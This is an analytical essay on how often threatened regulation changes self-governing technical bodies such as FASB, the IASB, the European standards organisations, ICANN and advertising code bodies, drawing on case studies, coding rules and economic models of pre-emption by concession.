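# How often threatened regulation changes self-governing technical bodies

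## What self-governing technical bodies are and how governments threaten them

A self-governing technical body is a private or mixed organisation whose members or experts write and apply technical rules that others depend on. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private board, writes the rules American listed companies use to report their profits. Three European organisations write the specifications manufacturers use to show that a toy or a lift meets EU safety law. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's domain name system. In many countries, an office funded by advertisers decides whether an advertisement is misleading. Governments rely on these bodies instead of doing the work themselves. When officials dislike a result, they sometimes issue a threat of regulation, which is a public signal that they will legislate, cut the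 body's funding, override it or replace it unless it changes something.

It is not obvious whether such a threat will work. Governments threaten these bodies because they need the work done, but that need is also a reason to doubt that they want to do it themselves. The political scientists Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, list the usual motives for handing such work over: governments lack the expertise, time or political attention, or want a policy to stay stable when the party in power changes. An official who took the work back would have to deal with these problems again. Baron and Larouche (2023), in *The European Standardisation System at a Crossroads*, warn that if the European Commission wrote technical specifications itself, it could lose access to the industry experts it now draws on. The European standards organisations supported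 the study and have an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dismiss for that reason alone, since American regulators have given much the same reason for leaving accounting rules to a private board.

Self-governing technical bodies also depend on governments. Many would matter far less if governments stopped relying on their rules, so they have something to lose. Related research on industry self-regulation has found that threats sometimes work. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that the threat of European legislation made the paper and PVC industries willing to regulate themselves. Niclas Meyer, in a London School of Economics paper, found that a similar threat failed in intermodal transport, which moves a single container by road, rail and water. It failed even though the industry thought the Commission's threat to legislate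 was very credible and officials had a good deal of control over the private process. Whether such threats work now also matters for the developers of the most capable AI systems. They have made public promises about safety that no law requires, and the prospect of legislation is one of the few means governments have of holding them to those promises.

### Where the bodies get their authority

Accounting boards owe their authority to securities regulators. In the United States, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the power to prescribe how companies prepare the accounts they file. The SEC has historically left this job to private bodies, and since 1973 to FASB. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, set conditions for this arrangement. When the SEC (2003) reaffirmed FASB's status, it explained that it may recognise a body's rules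 as "generally accepted" only if, among other things, the body is private, most of its trustees come from outside the accounting firms, and its members can change the rules promptly by majority vote. Companies must then follow those rules unless the SEC directs otherwise. The Act also requires companies that issue securities to pay an annual fee to support the board, and the SEC reviews that fee, so it has influence over the board's budget as well as its recognition.

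The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private board in London, has no single regulator in that position. Governments adopt its standards one jurisdiction at a time. In the EU, according to the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the board, the Commission first asks an advisory group for its opinion on each new standard, then adopts the standard into EU law only if a committee of experts from the member states supports it. A jurisdiction with a procedure like this can refuse a standard on its own territory. Jurisdictions have less leverage over the board's funding. The IFRS Foundation (2025) reported that just over a quarter of those that require the standards contribute to it, so most have no contribution to withdraw.

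The European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC (electrical goods) and ETSI (telecommunications), have special standing because the European Commission can ask them to draft standards. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* lets the Commission set a deadline and gives the organisation a month to accept or refuse. Only representatives of the national standards bodies may make that decision and vote to adopt the finished text. Nobody has to follow a standard. But some standards, called harmonised standards, are written at the Commission's request to support EU product law, and once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. If a member state or the European Parliament objects, the Commission can decline to publish the reference or withdraw it later. Baron and Larouche stress that the same organisations also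 serve industry directly, through standards that no official requested. This other work means they can survive if the government stops requesting standards.

ICANN governs largely by contract, with neither a regulator's recognition nor an official request behind it. Its founders incorporated it as a California non-profit in 1998. Companies that run generic domain endings such as .com, or sell names under them, sign agreements to follow ICANN's policies and pay its fees. A separate contract with the US Department of Commerce gave the American government a special position until that contract expired in 2016. Because ICANN is incorporated in California, it still answers to the state's courts and attorney general, and no other government has that authority over it.

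Advertising code bodies depend on the industry they regulate for money and cooperation. In Britain, advertisers pay a small levy on their spending on advertising space, which a separate company collects. The levy funds the Advertising Standards Authority, which handles complaints under codes that industry committees write. The Authority cannot fine anyone. Its main sanction against an advertiser that won't comply is to have newspapers, broadcasters and websites refuse the advertisement, so its power depends on their cooperation.

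### The shadow of hierarchy and co-regulation

Political scientists call the possibility of state intervention in private rule-making the "shadow of hierarchy." "Hierarchy" here means the power to command through legislation and the executive decisions that follow from it. Eckert and Héritier (2007) also include court rulings. According to Héritier and Lehmkuhl, the shadow can include inducements as well as threats, and whether firms comply depends on how likely they think legislators are to act and on what the legislators would do.

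A shadow is a standing condition, whereas a threat is an event within it. FASB has worked under the SEC's reserve power for its whole existence, and the SEC noted in 2003 that it had rarely declined to accept one of the board's standards. The SEC attributed this partly to its respect for the board's independence. Another possible explanation is that the board anticipates the SEC's reaction when drafting standards and gives way without being threatened. Either would result in few rejections, so anyone judging a particular threat has to ask what it added to the existing pressure.

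Héritier and Lehmkuhl also treat the government as a principal and the private body as its agent, and derive several hypotheses about when governments keep control. Two bear directly on technical bodies. The more technically complex the field, the less the government can control the agent. And a single body that answers to several governments with different preferences can more easily change the terms of the arrangement in its own favour. These theoretical predictions need testing against cases, but they give a reason to expect that a threat from one government will affect FASB differently from the IASB or ICANN.

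Scholars use "co-regulation" in more than one way. For Héritier and Lehmkuhl it means public and private actors making rules jointly. Just and Latzer (2004), in *Self- and Co-Regulation in the Mediamatics Sector*, place it third on a five-step scale of decreasing state involvement. The first two steps are state regulation, by legislature, executive and courts, and independent regulators. In co-regulation, private parties regulate on an explicit legal basis. The last two steps are self-regulation with minor state involvement, such as money or personnel, and self-regulation with none. The most useful definition for judging threats is close to Just and Latzer's. It treats co-regulation as an arrangement in which a private body applies the rules, backed by a public authority with legal powers.

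FASB fits that description, and so do the European organisations when they work on a Commission request. British broadcast advertising has fitted it since 2004, when the communications regulator Ofcom contracted complaint-handling out to the Advertising Standards Authority but kept its own powers over broadcasters. ICANN is nearer the self-regulating end. The difference affects how much work a government must do to carry out a threat. The SEC can set an accounting rule on its own authority, but ICANN's board knows that a government wanting to override it would have to pass a law, win a lawsuit or persuade other governments.

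### The forms a threat takes

*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) defines a threat broadly, as any statement or action, public or private, by which officials with regulatory power express or imply that they want someone to change their conduct, even if they never mention a consequence. Álvarez Ugarte sorts threats along two axes, from private to public and from informal to formal, and argues that officials who have taken a formal step towards regulation, such as a hearing or a legislative inquiry, are probably more committed to it. Counting only public threats leaves out private pressure, such as a telephone call, which may well be more common. But an outsider can date a public threat, read the demand and check afterwards what the body did.

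The plainest public threat is a bill in which legislators propose to write the rule themselves, forbid it, or give the body's work to a public agency. In the early 2000s, many members of Congress opposed FASB's plan to make companies record employees' stock options as an expense, as the accounting professor Jack Castonguay recalled to the trade publication CFO Dive, and some introduced bills to stop it. A well-drafted bill shows the body what the government would put in place of the body's own rule or process. Its weakness is that it needs a majority to pass.

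Legislators can instead threaten a body's funding. In July 2025, House Republicans proposed to bar the SEC from approving FASB's budget unless the board withdrew a rule requiring companies to disclose more about the taxes they pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025). Congress left the condition out of the spending law it passed late that year. Legislators can attach such a condition to a bill that has to pass anyway, and they don't have to write an accounting rule themselves. But they have no fallback either, because if the board holds out, the government has damaged a body whose rules it still needs.

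Refusing to recognise a rule is easier for officials, because often a regulator need only withhold or withdraw an approval. In September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned that the SEC might review a 2007 decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", Thomson Reuters reported. That decision lets foreign companies file accounts under international standards without reconciling them to American rules. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* named Shell and Rio Tinto among the companies that use the arrangement. Carrying out the warning would immediately burden companies like these, not the board, so the warning's effect depends partly on whether they are willing to lobby the board's funders.

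Officials can also threaten to bring in a rival body. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act puts no limit on the number of private boards the SEC may recognise. Several governments have at times wanted a United Nations agency to take over some of ICANN's work. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one that governs European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the new regulation would let other standards organisations contribute. It would also clarify the use of common specifications, technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself when there is no suitable harmonised standard. Support from outside government makes the threat of a rival more credible, and Adach (2026), writing for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, welcomed the plan in *Revision of Standardisation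 Regulation 1025/2012* and expected open-source organisations to benefit significantly.

Finally, a lawsuit moves the decision to a judge. Officials can often start one under existing law, but they cannot control how it ends, and a case that no official planned can shift power between governments and technical bodies just as much. Baron and Larouche trace the Commission's closer scrutiny of harmonised standards to *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 European Court of Justice judgment in a dispute between two Irish companies over building material. The Commission took the ruling to mean that it must supervise the standards more tightly, but Baron and Larouche think it read too much into the case.

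### What a threat demands

Officials may want a body to change a rule, its governance, or its members' behaviour. These demands need separate treatment because the body's power to comply differs for each.

When officials demand a different rule, the body can usually deliver it by its own vote, and anyone can compare the old text with the new. The FASB tax dispute involved a demand of this kind. The SEC said in a 2003 statement that FASB must use independent judgment for its standards to be unbiased and credible to investors. A board that rewrites a rule under political pressure therefore loses some of the credibility that made its rules worth recognising.

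Demands about governance concern who appoints the board, who votes and who pays. In 1996, in consultation with the SEC, the foundation that oversees FASB gave more trustee seats to people without a special interest in the outcome of accounting rules. A body can make such a change quickly and visibly, but it may take years to see whether its rules change as a result. Baron and Larouche, for instance, doubt that the faults the Commission finds in European standards have much to do with which interests sit on the committees. If they are right, new voting rules would not fix those faults.

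Behaviour is the hardest thing for a body to promise. An advertising code body can quickly adopt a strict rule on marketing to children, but advertisers and their agencies decide what children then see. The body has to monitor its members and be willing to punish them, even after officials have moved on to other issues. Héritier and Eckert found a weakness here in the paper and PVC industries. The threat of legislation led firms to negotiate, but once they had averted it, they carried out their commitments under only a weak "shadow of hierarchy", or threat of government intervention.

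Officials sometimes make both kinds of demand at once. In one speech, SEC chair Atkins asked for secure funding for the IASB, which is a demand about governance, and insisted that its standards must not become "a backdoor to achieve political or social agendas", which is a demand about the rules. A board that receives both can meet the easier one and report progress.

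## How to count threats and outcomes, and what existing studies found

Measuring how often threats of regulation work requires listing the threats and classifying what happened after each one. No complete list of threats against self-governing technical bodies seems to have been published. The research is scattered across industries. Álvarez Ugarte cites studies of utility prices, breakfast cereals, hedge funds and Swedish textiles, among others, and most of these studies concern firms. Records of the promises that threats produce are also poor. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, reviewed voluntary schemes in *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015). Its researchers had to search the web for schemes because there was no comprehensive database. American federal agencies publish a list of their planned rules twice a year, which would help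 in counting formal proposals, but it leaves out threats made through speeches, bills and spending conditions.

### What counts as a threat

A usable rule is to count a public statement as a threat only if it meets three conditions. It must come from a named official or institution with some role in carrying out the threat, such as a vote, a signature or the right to sue. It must contain a demand specific enough that an outsider could later check whether the body met it. And it must include a consequence, such as legislation, a funding cut, an override or a replacement. "The board should listen more to investors" fails because it has no checkable demand and no consequence. SEC chair Paul Atkins's 2025 warning to the IASB passes because he stated both a demand and a consequence. His remark about political and social agendas would count only if he had attached a consequence to it.

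The rule is much narrower than Álvarez Ugarte's definition, which does not require a stated consequence, and it misses some real threats. In the 1970s Richard Wiley, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, pressed broadcasters to adopt a "Family Hour" policy to protect children. They complied quickly, though he later testified that he had only been sharing some thoughts. The narrow rule excludes this case even though the pressure seems to have worked. The broad definition includes it, but coders must then decide whether to count each speech in which an official sounded annoyed, and two coders would rarely produce the same list.

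If an institution repeats a demand, the coder should record one threat, dated from the first statement that has all three parts. Otherwise, campaigns that repeat a demand more often would count for more. Two different demands in one speech count as two threats, because the body may meet one and ignore the other.

A reasonable default is for the coder to look for changes within three years of the threat, or longer if the official sets a later deadline. Technical committees work slowly, so a coder using a one-year window would record "no change" for a body that was halfway through drafting one. Over ten years, the coder would attribute almost any change to the threat. The choice of window is still a judgement, so a careful coder would also report the results at two and five years. The five-year check is especially important for demands about behaviour, because officials may have stopped watching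 by then. A threat whose window is still open counts as pending and is excluded from the rate. The House Republicans' July 2025 proposal on FASB's tax disclosure rule will be pending until July 2028.

### The five outcomes

When the window closes, the coder gives each threat one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the coder must find |
|---|---|
| Substantive change | Binding rules, powers, funding or measured behaviour changed in a way that answers the demand |
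| Symbolic change | The body produced a new code, pledge or committee, but rules and behaviour stayed largely as they were |
| No change | The body did nothing that answers the demand, and the government did not act |
| Threat carried out | The government legislated, cut funding, overrode the body or replaced it |
| Backfire | The body or its members moved further from the demand, or the government lost influence that it had before |

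A case can pass through several of these outcomes. For example, a body might publish a pledge that satisfies no one and then lose its powers to a new agency. The coder records the final outcome, here "threat carried out", and notes the pledge separately. The official may be content with that result, even though the threat did not persuade the body.

The hardest coding decision is whether a change is substantive or symbolic. A rule change is substantive if anyone bound by the rule must now do something different. For behaviour, the coder has to measure what officials complained about, because compliance with the industry's own promise can be a poor substitute. RSPB gives the example of the International Food and Beverage Alliance, a group of multinational companies that made pledges about marketing to children. Monitoring commissioned by the alliance found that its members complied more than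 90% of the time, yet children's exposure to marketing for unhealthy products fell only slightly. Many companies had never joined, and the pledges typically covered only programmes in which 35–50% of the audience was under 12. If officials had demanded that children see fewer such advertisements, the change was closer to symbolic, though a coder who relied on the compliance figure would call it substantive.

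None of these outcomes shows why a body changed, so the cause needs a separate entry with one of three grades: documents show that the threat caused the change, only the timing suggests that it did, or another cause is just as plausible. Two people should code every case independently and publish their disagreements.

### An invented case, step by step

Suppose a private council of engineers writes a country's lift safety rules. On 3 March 2020 the housing minister tells parliament that the council must require emergency brakes on old lifts by the end of 2021. She says that if it doesn't, she will introduce a bill to give its work to her ministry.

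The statement qualifies as a threat because the minister can introduce bills, anyone can check whether the rules require brakes, and she has said what she will do if they don't. The window runs to March 2023. Before looking at what happened next, the coder reads the council's last work plan from before the speech. It proposed brakes for new lifts only, so the council was not already planning to do what the minister wanted.

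In September 2020 the council sets up a task force and publishes a voluntary code. If the window closed here, the outcome would be symbolic change. In August 2021 an old lift falls in a department store and kills two people, and insurers begin asking building owners about brakes. In November the council votes for a binding rule that requires brakes on old lifts in buildings of more than six floors, which contain 40% of the country's old lifts. The minister drops her bill.

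The coder records substantive change because the owners of tall buildings must now fit brakes, but notes that the rule covers only 40% of the lifts at issue. This looks like pre-emption by concession, in which a body concedes just enough to make legislation less likely. A stricter coder might count only full compliance, so the total is worth reporting both ways.

The cause is harder to settle because the minutes of the November meeting mention both the minister's bill and the accident. The coder therefore marks another cause as equally plausible. The case counts as a threat followed by substantive change, but not as a change that a threat demonstrably caused.

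### How missing cases change the rate

Even perfect coding cannot correct for threats missing from the list, and private threats are the hardest to find. If an official telephones the head of a standards body and the body quietly amends a draft, neither has much reason to tell anyone. The Family Hour episode is documented because the Writers Guild, a third party, went to court, and Álvarez Ugarte argues that such litigation is rare. The missing cases probably include many successful threats, since an official has no need to go public if the body gives way quietly.

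Forgotten public threats have the opposite effect on the rate. Historians and journalists write about long fights, such as the one over stock options, and rarely about a bill that died in committee while the body carried on as before. Suppose a researcher finds 20 well-known threats, 8 of which led to substantive change. The table shows how the rate changes if there were also 10 private threats, of which 8 succeeded, and 20 forgotten public ones that achieved nothing.

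| Threats on the list | Substantive changes | Total threats | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known threats only | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| With the private threats added | 16 | 30 | 53% |
| With the forgotten public threats added | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| With both added | 16 | 50 | 32% |

The rate ranges from 20% to 53% even when every case is coded correctly. To miss fewer forgotten threats, a researcher can start from what officials said and wrote. They could read every hearing of a particular committee over ten years, or every bill that names a particular board, and list all the threats before checking any outcomes. This would still miss private threats, so the rate would cover only public ones.

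Bodies also change their rules without being threatened. Suppose a quarter of similar, unthreatened bodies made the same kind of change within three years. Out of 20 threatened bodies, about 5 would then have changed anyway. If 8 did change, the threats account for roughly 3 of those changes, or 15% of the threatened bodies. This estimate is only sound if officials picked their targets at random. They may well prefer to threaten bodies that look ready to give way, in which case it is too high.

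### Do threats produce promises?

Several studies of firms and industries suggest that threatened regulation changes behavior. Héritier and Eckert's 2008 article on the paper and PVC industries used case studies to trace how each industry reacted to the prospect of a law, which is usually impossible with a large dataset. But both industries made environmental commitments, so the two cases cannot show how often an industry refuses. The failed threat in intermodal transport shows that some do. Different researchers picked these three cases for different reasons, so two successes out of three cannot be read as a general success rate.

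Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to Public and Private Politics*, used statistics to test whether environmental shareholder resolutions and threats of regulation by American states lead companies to disclose their climate strategies. According to the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Dow Chemical, Exxon Mobil and Monsanto were among the companies that received such resolutions between 2004 and 2006 and then shared data in 2006 and 2007 with the Carbon Disclosure Project, a London-based organisation that publishes companies' climate data. Reid and Toffel report that a firm was more likely to disclose when states threatened to regulate its industry, and also when they threatened to regulate other industries.

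The effect of threats on other industries complicates the comparison with unthreatened bodies. If a threat against one accounting board makes another more careful, using the second board as an unthreatened baseline will make threats look weaker than they are. A coder should therefore also record recent threats against neighbouring bodies.

Hsueh (2019), in *Voluntary climate action and credible regulatory threat*, examined one federal proposal, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Clean Power Plan, which was meant to cut emissions from power stations. Her sample was the Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies, from 2011 to 2015. Her statistical model separates whether a firm took part in carbon disclosure from how fully it did so, while allowing for a link between the two. She found that American firms acted early, in anticipation of stricter rules. The Supreme Court suspended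 the plan in 2016 and it never took effect, so the firms were responding to a rule they expected.

Disclosure is fairly easy for a company, however. Sharing data is a substantive change if officials only wanted information, but closer to a symbolic one if they wanted lower emissions. These results are good evidence that firms notice threats, but they don't show that threats can make firms do something expensive.

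### Do firms keep the promises?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked which of the facilities that had promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

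A promise made under an explicit threat was a weaker sign of what a facility would do next, which casts doubt on whether threats produce lasting change. Short and Toffel's explanation is that self-regulation draws on an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply, which heavy-handed enforcement can undermine. Facilities that volunteer may also simply be more willing to comply in the first place. But the threat in this study was of punishment under an existing law, which Álvarez Ugarte rightly distinguishes from a threat of new regulation. A facility that has already broken the law has much less room to bargain than an industry facing a bill that may never pass. The finding about surveillance probably applies more readily to threats of new regulation, since officials can keep watching after a bill is no longer pending.

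RSPB has the broadest evidence on whether promises achieve anything. Its researchers scored 161 voluntary schemes, 68% of them environmental and 58% from the EU, on up to three measures. A scheme scored low on target achievement if it met half or fewer of its targets, and low on uptake if half or fewer of the relevant firms took part. It scored low on ambition if its targets asked for no more than business as usual or fell short of the policy goal. The measures need to be considered together because their effects combine. In RSPB's example, if half of an industry's firms join a scheme to cut emissions by 20%, and four-fifths of those that join reach the target, the industry's emissions fall by only 8%.

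Of the schemes assessed on each measure, 64% scored low on achievement, 78% on ambition and 57% on uptake. Overall, 82% scored low on at least one. The charity campaigns for environmental regulation and would have welcomed this result, but it published its scoring rules and a list of the schemes. The data are a more serious weakness, because only 16% of the schemes had enough information for all three measures, and some of it came from the industries themselves. In most cases, the researchers also could not tell whether a scheme had caused the changes they saw.

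Schemes did better when they ran alongside regulation or fiscal incentives, or under a threat of regulation. Of these, 34% had no low score on any measure assessed, compared with 8% of the rest. On an impact scale from 0 to 1, schemes under a threat averaged 0.24, schemes alongside regulation or incentives averaged 0.25, and the others averaged 0.06. So threats seem to help, although about two-thirds of the government-backed or threatened schemes still scored low on at least one measure.

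RSPB calls the comparison "indicative only" because its researchers documented such backing for just 39% of the schemes and grouped all the others together, including those for which they had no information. Roughly 21 of the 63 schemes with known backing performed well, compared with 8 of the other 98. If 30 of those 98 had in fact been under an unrecorded threat, and all 30 had performed badly, the success rate for schemes with backing would fall to 23% and the rate for the rest would rise to 12%. The gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to 11. This is plausible because successful schemes may attract fuller write-ups, a bias that RSPB itself raises.

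There is some evidence that official pressure can change a firm's internal practices. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* examines how American petroleum companies responded to climate activists from 1982 to 2010. Companies tended to adopt new practices internally when activists testified at congressional hearings, and to change how they presented themselves publicly when activists protested against them directly. The more protest a company faced, the less it responded to the hearings. A hearing with activist testimony is weaker than a threat, because officials may not have demanded anything, but it does bring the issue to people who can legislate.

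### What may not apply to rule-writing bodies

Nearly all of this evidence is about firms, and a firm can usually do what it promises. Exxon Mobil's managers, for example, can decide to fill in a questionnaire. A standards organisation has to win a vote among members who may disagree about the demand, and some may prefer government rules to the proposed compromise. An accounting board that gives way also risks its credibility, while a company that discloses information may even improve its reputation. Reid and Toffel's and Hsueh's results are therefore weak grounds for expecting FASB or the IASB to yield.

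Héritier and Eckert's cases are closer to European standards committees, because whole industries had to agree on a common position. But those industries were making promises about their own conduct, whereas a standards committee writes specifications that others will rely on, often including companies that had no part in drafting them.

The evidence applies best to advertising code bodies. Like RSPB's schemes, they succeed only if enough firms take part, the rules require something new and the firms obey them. Short and Toffel's finding about surveillance is also relevant because these bodies have to monitor their members. The evidence applies less well to accounting boards and standards organisations. Officials often want these bodies to adopt a particular rule text, and once they have adopted it, there may be no later promise to break.

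## How to work out whether a body should give way

Research on firms shows that threats sometimes work, but someone watching a particular threat needs to know whether it will work on the body concerned. It helps to calculate what the body stands to lose. Let p be the probability that the government legislates if the body refuses, and let C be the body's loss if that happens. The body then loses pC on average by refusing. If giving way would completely remove the risk of legislation, a risk-neutral body, meaning one that cares only about average losses, should accept any concession that involves a loss smaller than pC.

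In the invented lift safety example, the housing minister threatens to give the council's work to her ministry unless the council requires emergency brakes on old lifts. Suppose losing the work would cost the council and its members $10 million in fees, staff and influence, and the bill has a 30% chance of passing. Refusing would then cost them $3 million on average, so the council should agree if brakes on all old lifts would cost them $2.8 million. If its lawyers later put the chance at 20%, refusing would cost only $2 million on average, and the council should refuse.

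*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) uses the same logic to model a regulator and a polluting firm that bargain while legislation is possible. In the model, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, but the firm generally cuts pollution more when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the firm may cut as much as would be best for society. An agreement is therefore weak evidence that the threat was strong, because even a feeble threat can produce an agreement to make small cuts.

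### When a smaller concession will do

A body can usually offer less than the official asked for, and the official may still legislate afterwards. A concession is then worth the fall in p multiplied by C. Suppose the council faces a 30% risk of legislation and has three options.

| Concession | Cost | Risk of legislation afterwards | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | $0.5m | 20% | $1.0m | $0.5m |
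| Binding rule for tall buildings | $1.2m | 5% | $2.5m | $1.3m |
| Binding rule for all old lifts | $2.8m | 0% | $3.0m | $0.2m |

Full compliance is still better than refusing, but the council does best with the rule for tall buildings. This is pre-emption by concession.

A louder campaign might not change the council's choice. If the minister doubled every risk in the example, the tall-building rule would be worth $3.8 million to the council and full compliance $3.2 million. She would do better to make partial concessions less rewarding. With the starting risk still at 30%, full compliance becomes the best option if the council believes that the tall-building rule would leave a risk above 16% and the voluntary code a risk above 23%. So it matters a great deal whether officials have said how they will respond to a partial concession.

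### Members who let others pay

The council's members would pay for the concession, and each would prefer that the others paid. If ten companies of equal size share all the costs in the example, the tall-building rule saves each $250,000 on average and costs each $120,000. If the council could only ask for volunteers, it would need at least five companies. With only four, each would pay $300,000 of the $1.2 million total and would do better to drop out.

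Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and will otherwise tax both firms at $4 a unit. A firm that keeps polluting and escapes the tax earns $100. If both firms cut equally, each earns $96. If one makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. If neither does enough, each pays the tax and earns $64.

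Each firm would rather do all the work than pay the tax, but would prefer to leave the work to the other. The predicted result is that one firm cuts and the other free-rides. The regulator still gets its 16 units, but at a higher total cost, because each further cut costs a firm more than the last. Together the firms earn $184, whereas they would have earned $192 before tax if the tax had made them share the work. With a tougher target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so it would have no reason to act alone and the agreement might collapse.

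Segerson and Miceli were less optimistic, concluding that free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson's result depends on the participants making up any shortfall and on the tax being certain if they don't, but real threats are rarely that certain. Free-riding is also less of a problem for a body whose rules bind everyone, as FASB's standards bind listed American companies, than for a scheme companies can decline to join, such as a food marketing pledge.

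### Why a body may wait

Legislation takes time, and a loss several years away matters less than an immediate one. If the lift council discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $10 million loss in three years counts as about $7.5 million today. At a 30% risk, the expected cost of refusing is about $2.25 million, so full compliance, which costs $2.8 million, is no longer worthwhile.

Waiting also lets the council learn more about the threat. Suppose an election is due next year. If the minister's party wins, the risk of legislation rises to 60%, and if it loses, the threat disappears. If the party is equally likely to win or lose, the risk today is still 30%. Conceding in full now costs $2.8 million for certain, while conceding only if the party wins costs $1.4 million on average. The council should therefore wait, provided the minister would still accept the concession after the election. She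 can remove that option by setting a deadline before the election, but only if the council believes she will act once the deadline passes.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, found a similar trade-off in a model that follows regulation, self-regulation and boycotts over time. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. An official who invites a body to solve a problem itself may therefore save money but wait longer for the result.

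### When the government would really act

Passing the bill would use up parliamentary time, start a fight with the industry and oblige the minister's ministry to hire engineers. She will carry out her threat only if she gains more than she loses by acting. Suppose brakes on every old lift are worth $5 million to her. If the bill would cost her $3 million, the council should take her threat seriously. If it would cost her $6 million, she would not go through with it, but she could still give the same speech, so the council can't judge the threat by how forceful it sounds.

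Costs like these depend partly on the kind of work the government would take over. *Allocating lawmaking powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007) models a legislature that passes a vague law, which either the government or the industry then adjusts in the light of experience. The model assumes that industry can do this more cheaply because it knows more and its procedures are less formal. This advantage matters more when a law's effects are less predictable. A threat to take over fast-changing technical work should therefore be less believable than a threat to take over a stable rulebook. However, the assumption that industry has lower costs would have to be checked for each body.

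In *Legislative Threats* (2006), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck used game theory and ten case studies to work out when a threat of legislation changes behaviour. The threat must be credible, meaning that its target believes the legislator is serious, and the target must also think the law is sufficiently likely to pass. A senator who is sincere but has no majority can meet the first condition and fail the second.

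In the lift example, the 30% risk might combine a 60% chance that the minister introduces her bill with a 50% chance that parliament passes it. If her party lost its majority and the chance of passage fell to 10%, the overall risk would be 6%. Refusing would cost the council only $600,000 on average, even though she was still as likely to introduce the bill.

According to Halfteck, a threat can be credible because legislators have committed themselves in advance, have a reputation for following through, or are so emotionally invested that they would act even against their own interests. Every such threat also contains a promise not to legislate if the body complies, and the body has to believe this promise too. If it expects the minister to take over its work whatever it does, it gains nothing by conceding.

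### Why bodies offer just enough

The minister's calculation also shows how much the council has to concede. The tall-building rule covers 40% of the old lifts. If that gives her 40% of what she wanted, the bill would gain her only another $3 million, which is what it would cost, so she would have no reason to pass it. The council might still see a 5% risk because it cannot know her figures exactly.

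In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) modelled organisations such as the New York Stock Exchange that police their own members for fraud. An organisation that puts its members first investigates less often than customers would like. When the government threatens to investigate as well, the organisation investigates more often, but only enough to keep the government out. Several other economic models have the same result.

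Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned this model into a laboratory game. In the main version, a self-regulator with no government watching earns the most, 17 points, by investigating 32% of the cases in which a member reports a poor return to a client. If a government is watching, the same rate provokes government investigations and the self-regulator earns 10 points. Raising its rate to 67% prevents those investigations and earns it 11.

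The experimenters had 168 people in Prague play versions of the game for ten rounds. At first, fewer than half of the pairs typically made the choices the theory predicts. By the last few rounds, 50–60% did, compared with the 11% expected if they had chosen at random. Players in the government's role almost always gave the best reply by the end. Those playing the self-regulator struggled more, because they had to work out in advance how the government would respond.

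This only partly confirms the model, although Van Koten and Ortmann regard it as confirmation. After nine rounds of practice with the payoffs in front of them, 40–50% of pairs still missed the predicted outcome. A real board has to guess the payoffs and may face a serious threat only once in a decade, so some boards will hold out when they should give way, and others will give up too much.

Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, modelled two firms or funds that compete for investors' money and would rather not reveal much. For risky investments, they disclose just enough that the remaining benefit of regulation equals its cost. This often works only if one discloses more than the other, which brings back the free-rider problem. Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest this may be an important reason self-regulation fails, and mention hedge funds, which did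 not increase their transparency enough to avert new American and European rules after the financial crisis. Disclosing just enough to avert regulation can still be good for the public, and when the investments carry little risk, both managers and investors may prefer it to the alternative.

Firms can also act before any official has made a threat. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a situation in which consumers who want a law must first organise politically, and firms can restrain themselves just enough that organising isn't worth the trouble. The paper also examines releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Firms reduced their releases when the threat increased. This is evidence about real behaviour, although rising membership may also reflect pressure from customers or neighbours that has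 little to do with legislation.

### Do modest concessions reduce the demand for law?

Pre-emption works only if the people who want a law are satisfied with less. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked how strongly people supported strict measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. They varied whether companies promised containers with 70% or 30% recycled content, and whether all or half of the companies in the industry took part.

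Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, especially when every company joined. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) described in an article for Stanford's business school, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies made the weaker promise, and 4% when all made the stronger one. The weaker promise therefore achieved most of the reduction when every company made it. An industry that only wants to avoid legislation would do better to recruit more companies than to write tougher rules, and an official who wants substantive change should not be reassured by high participation.

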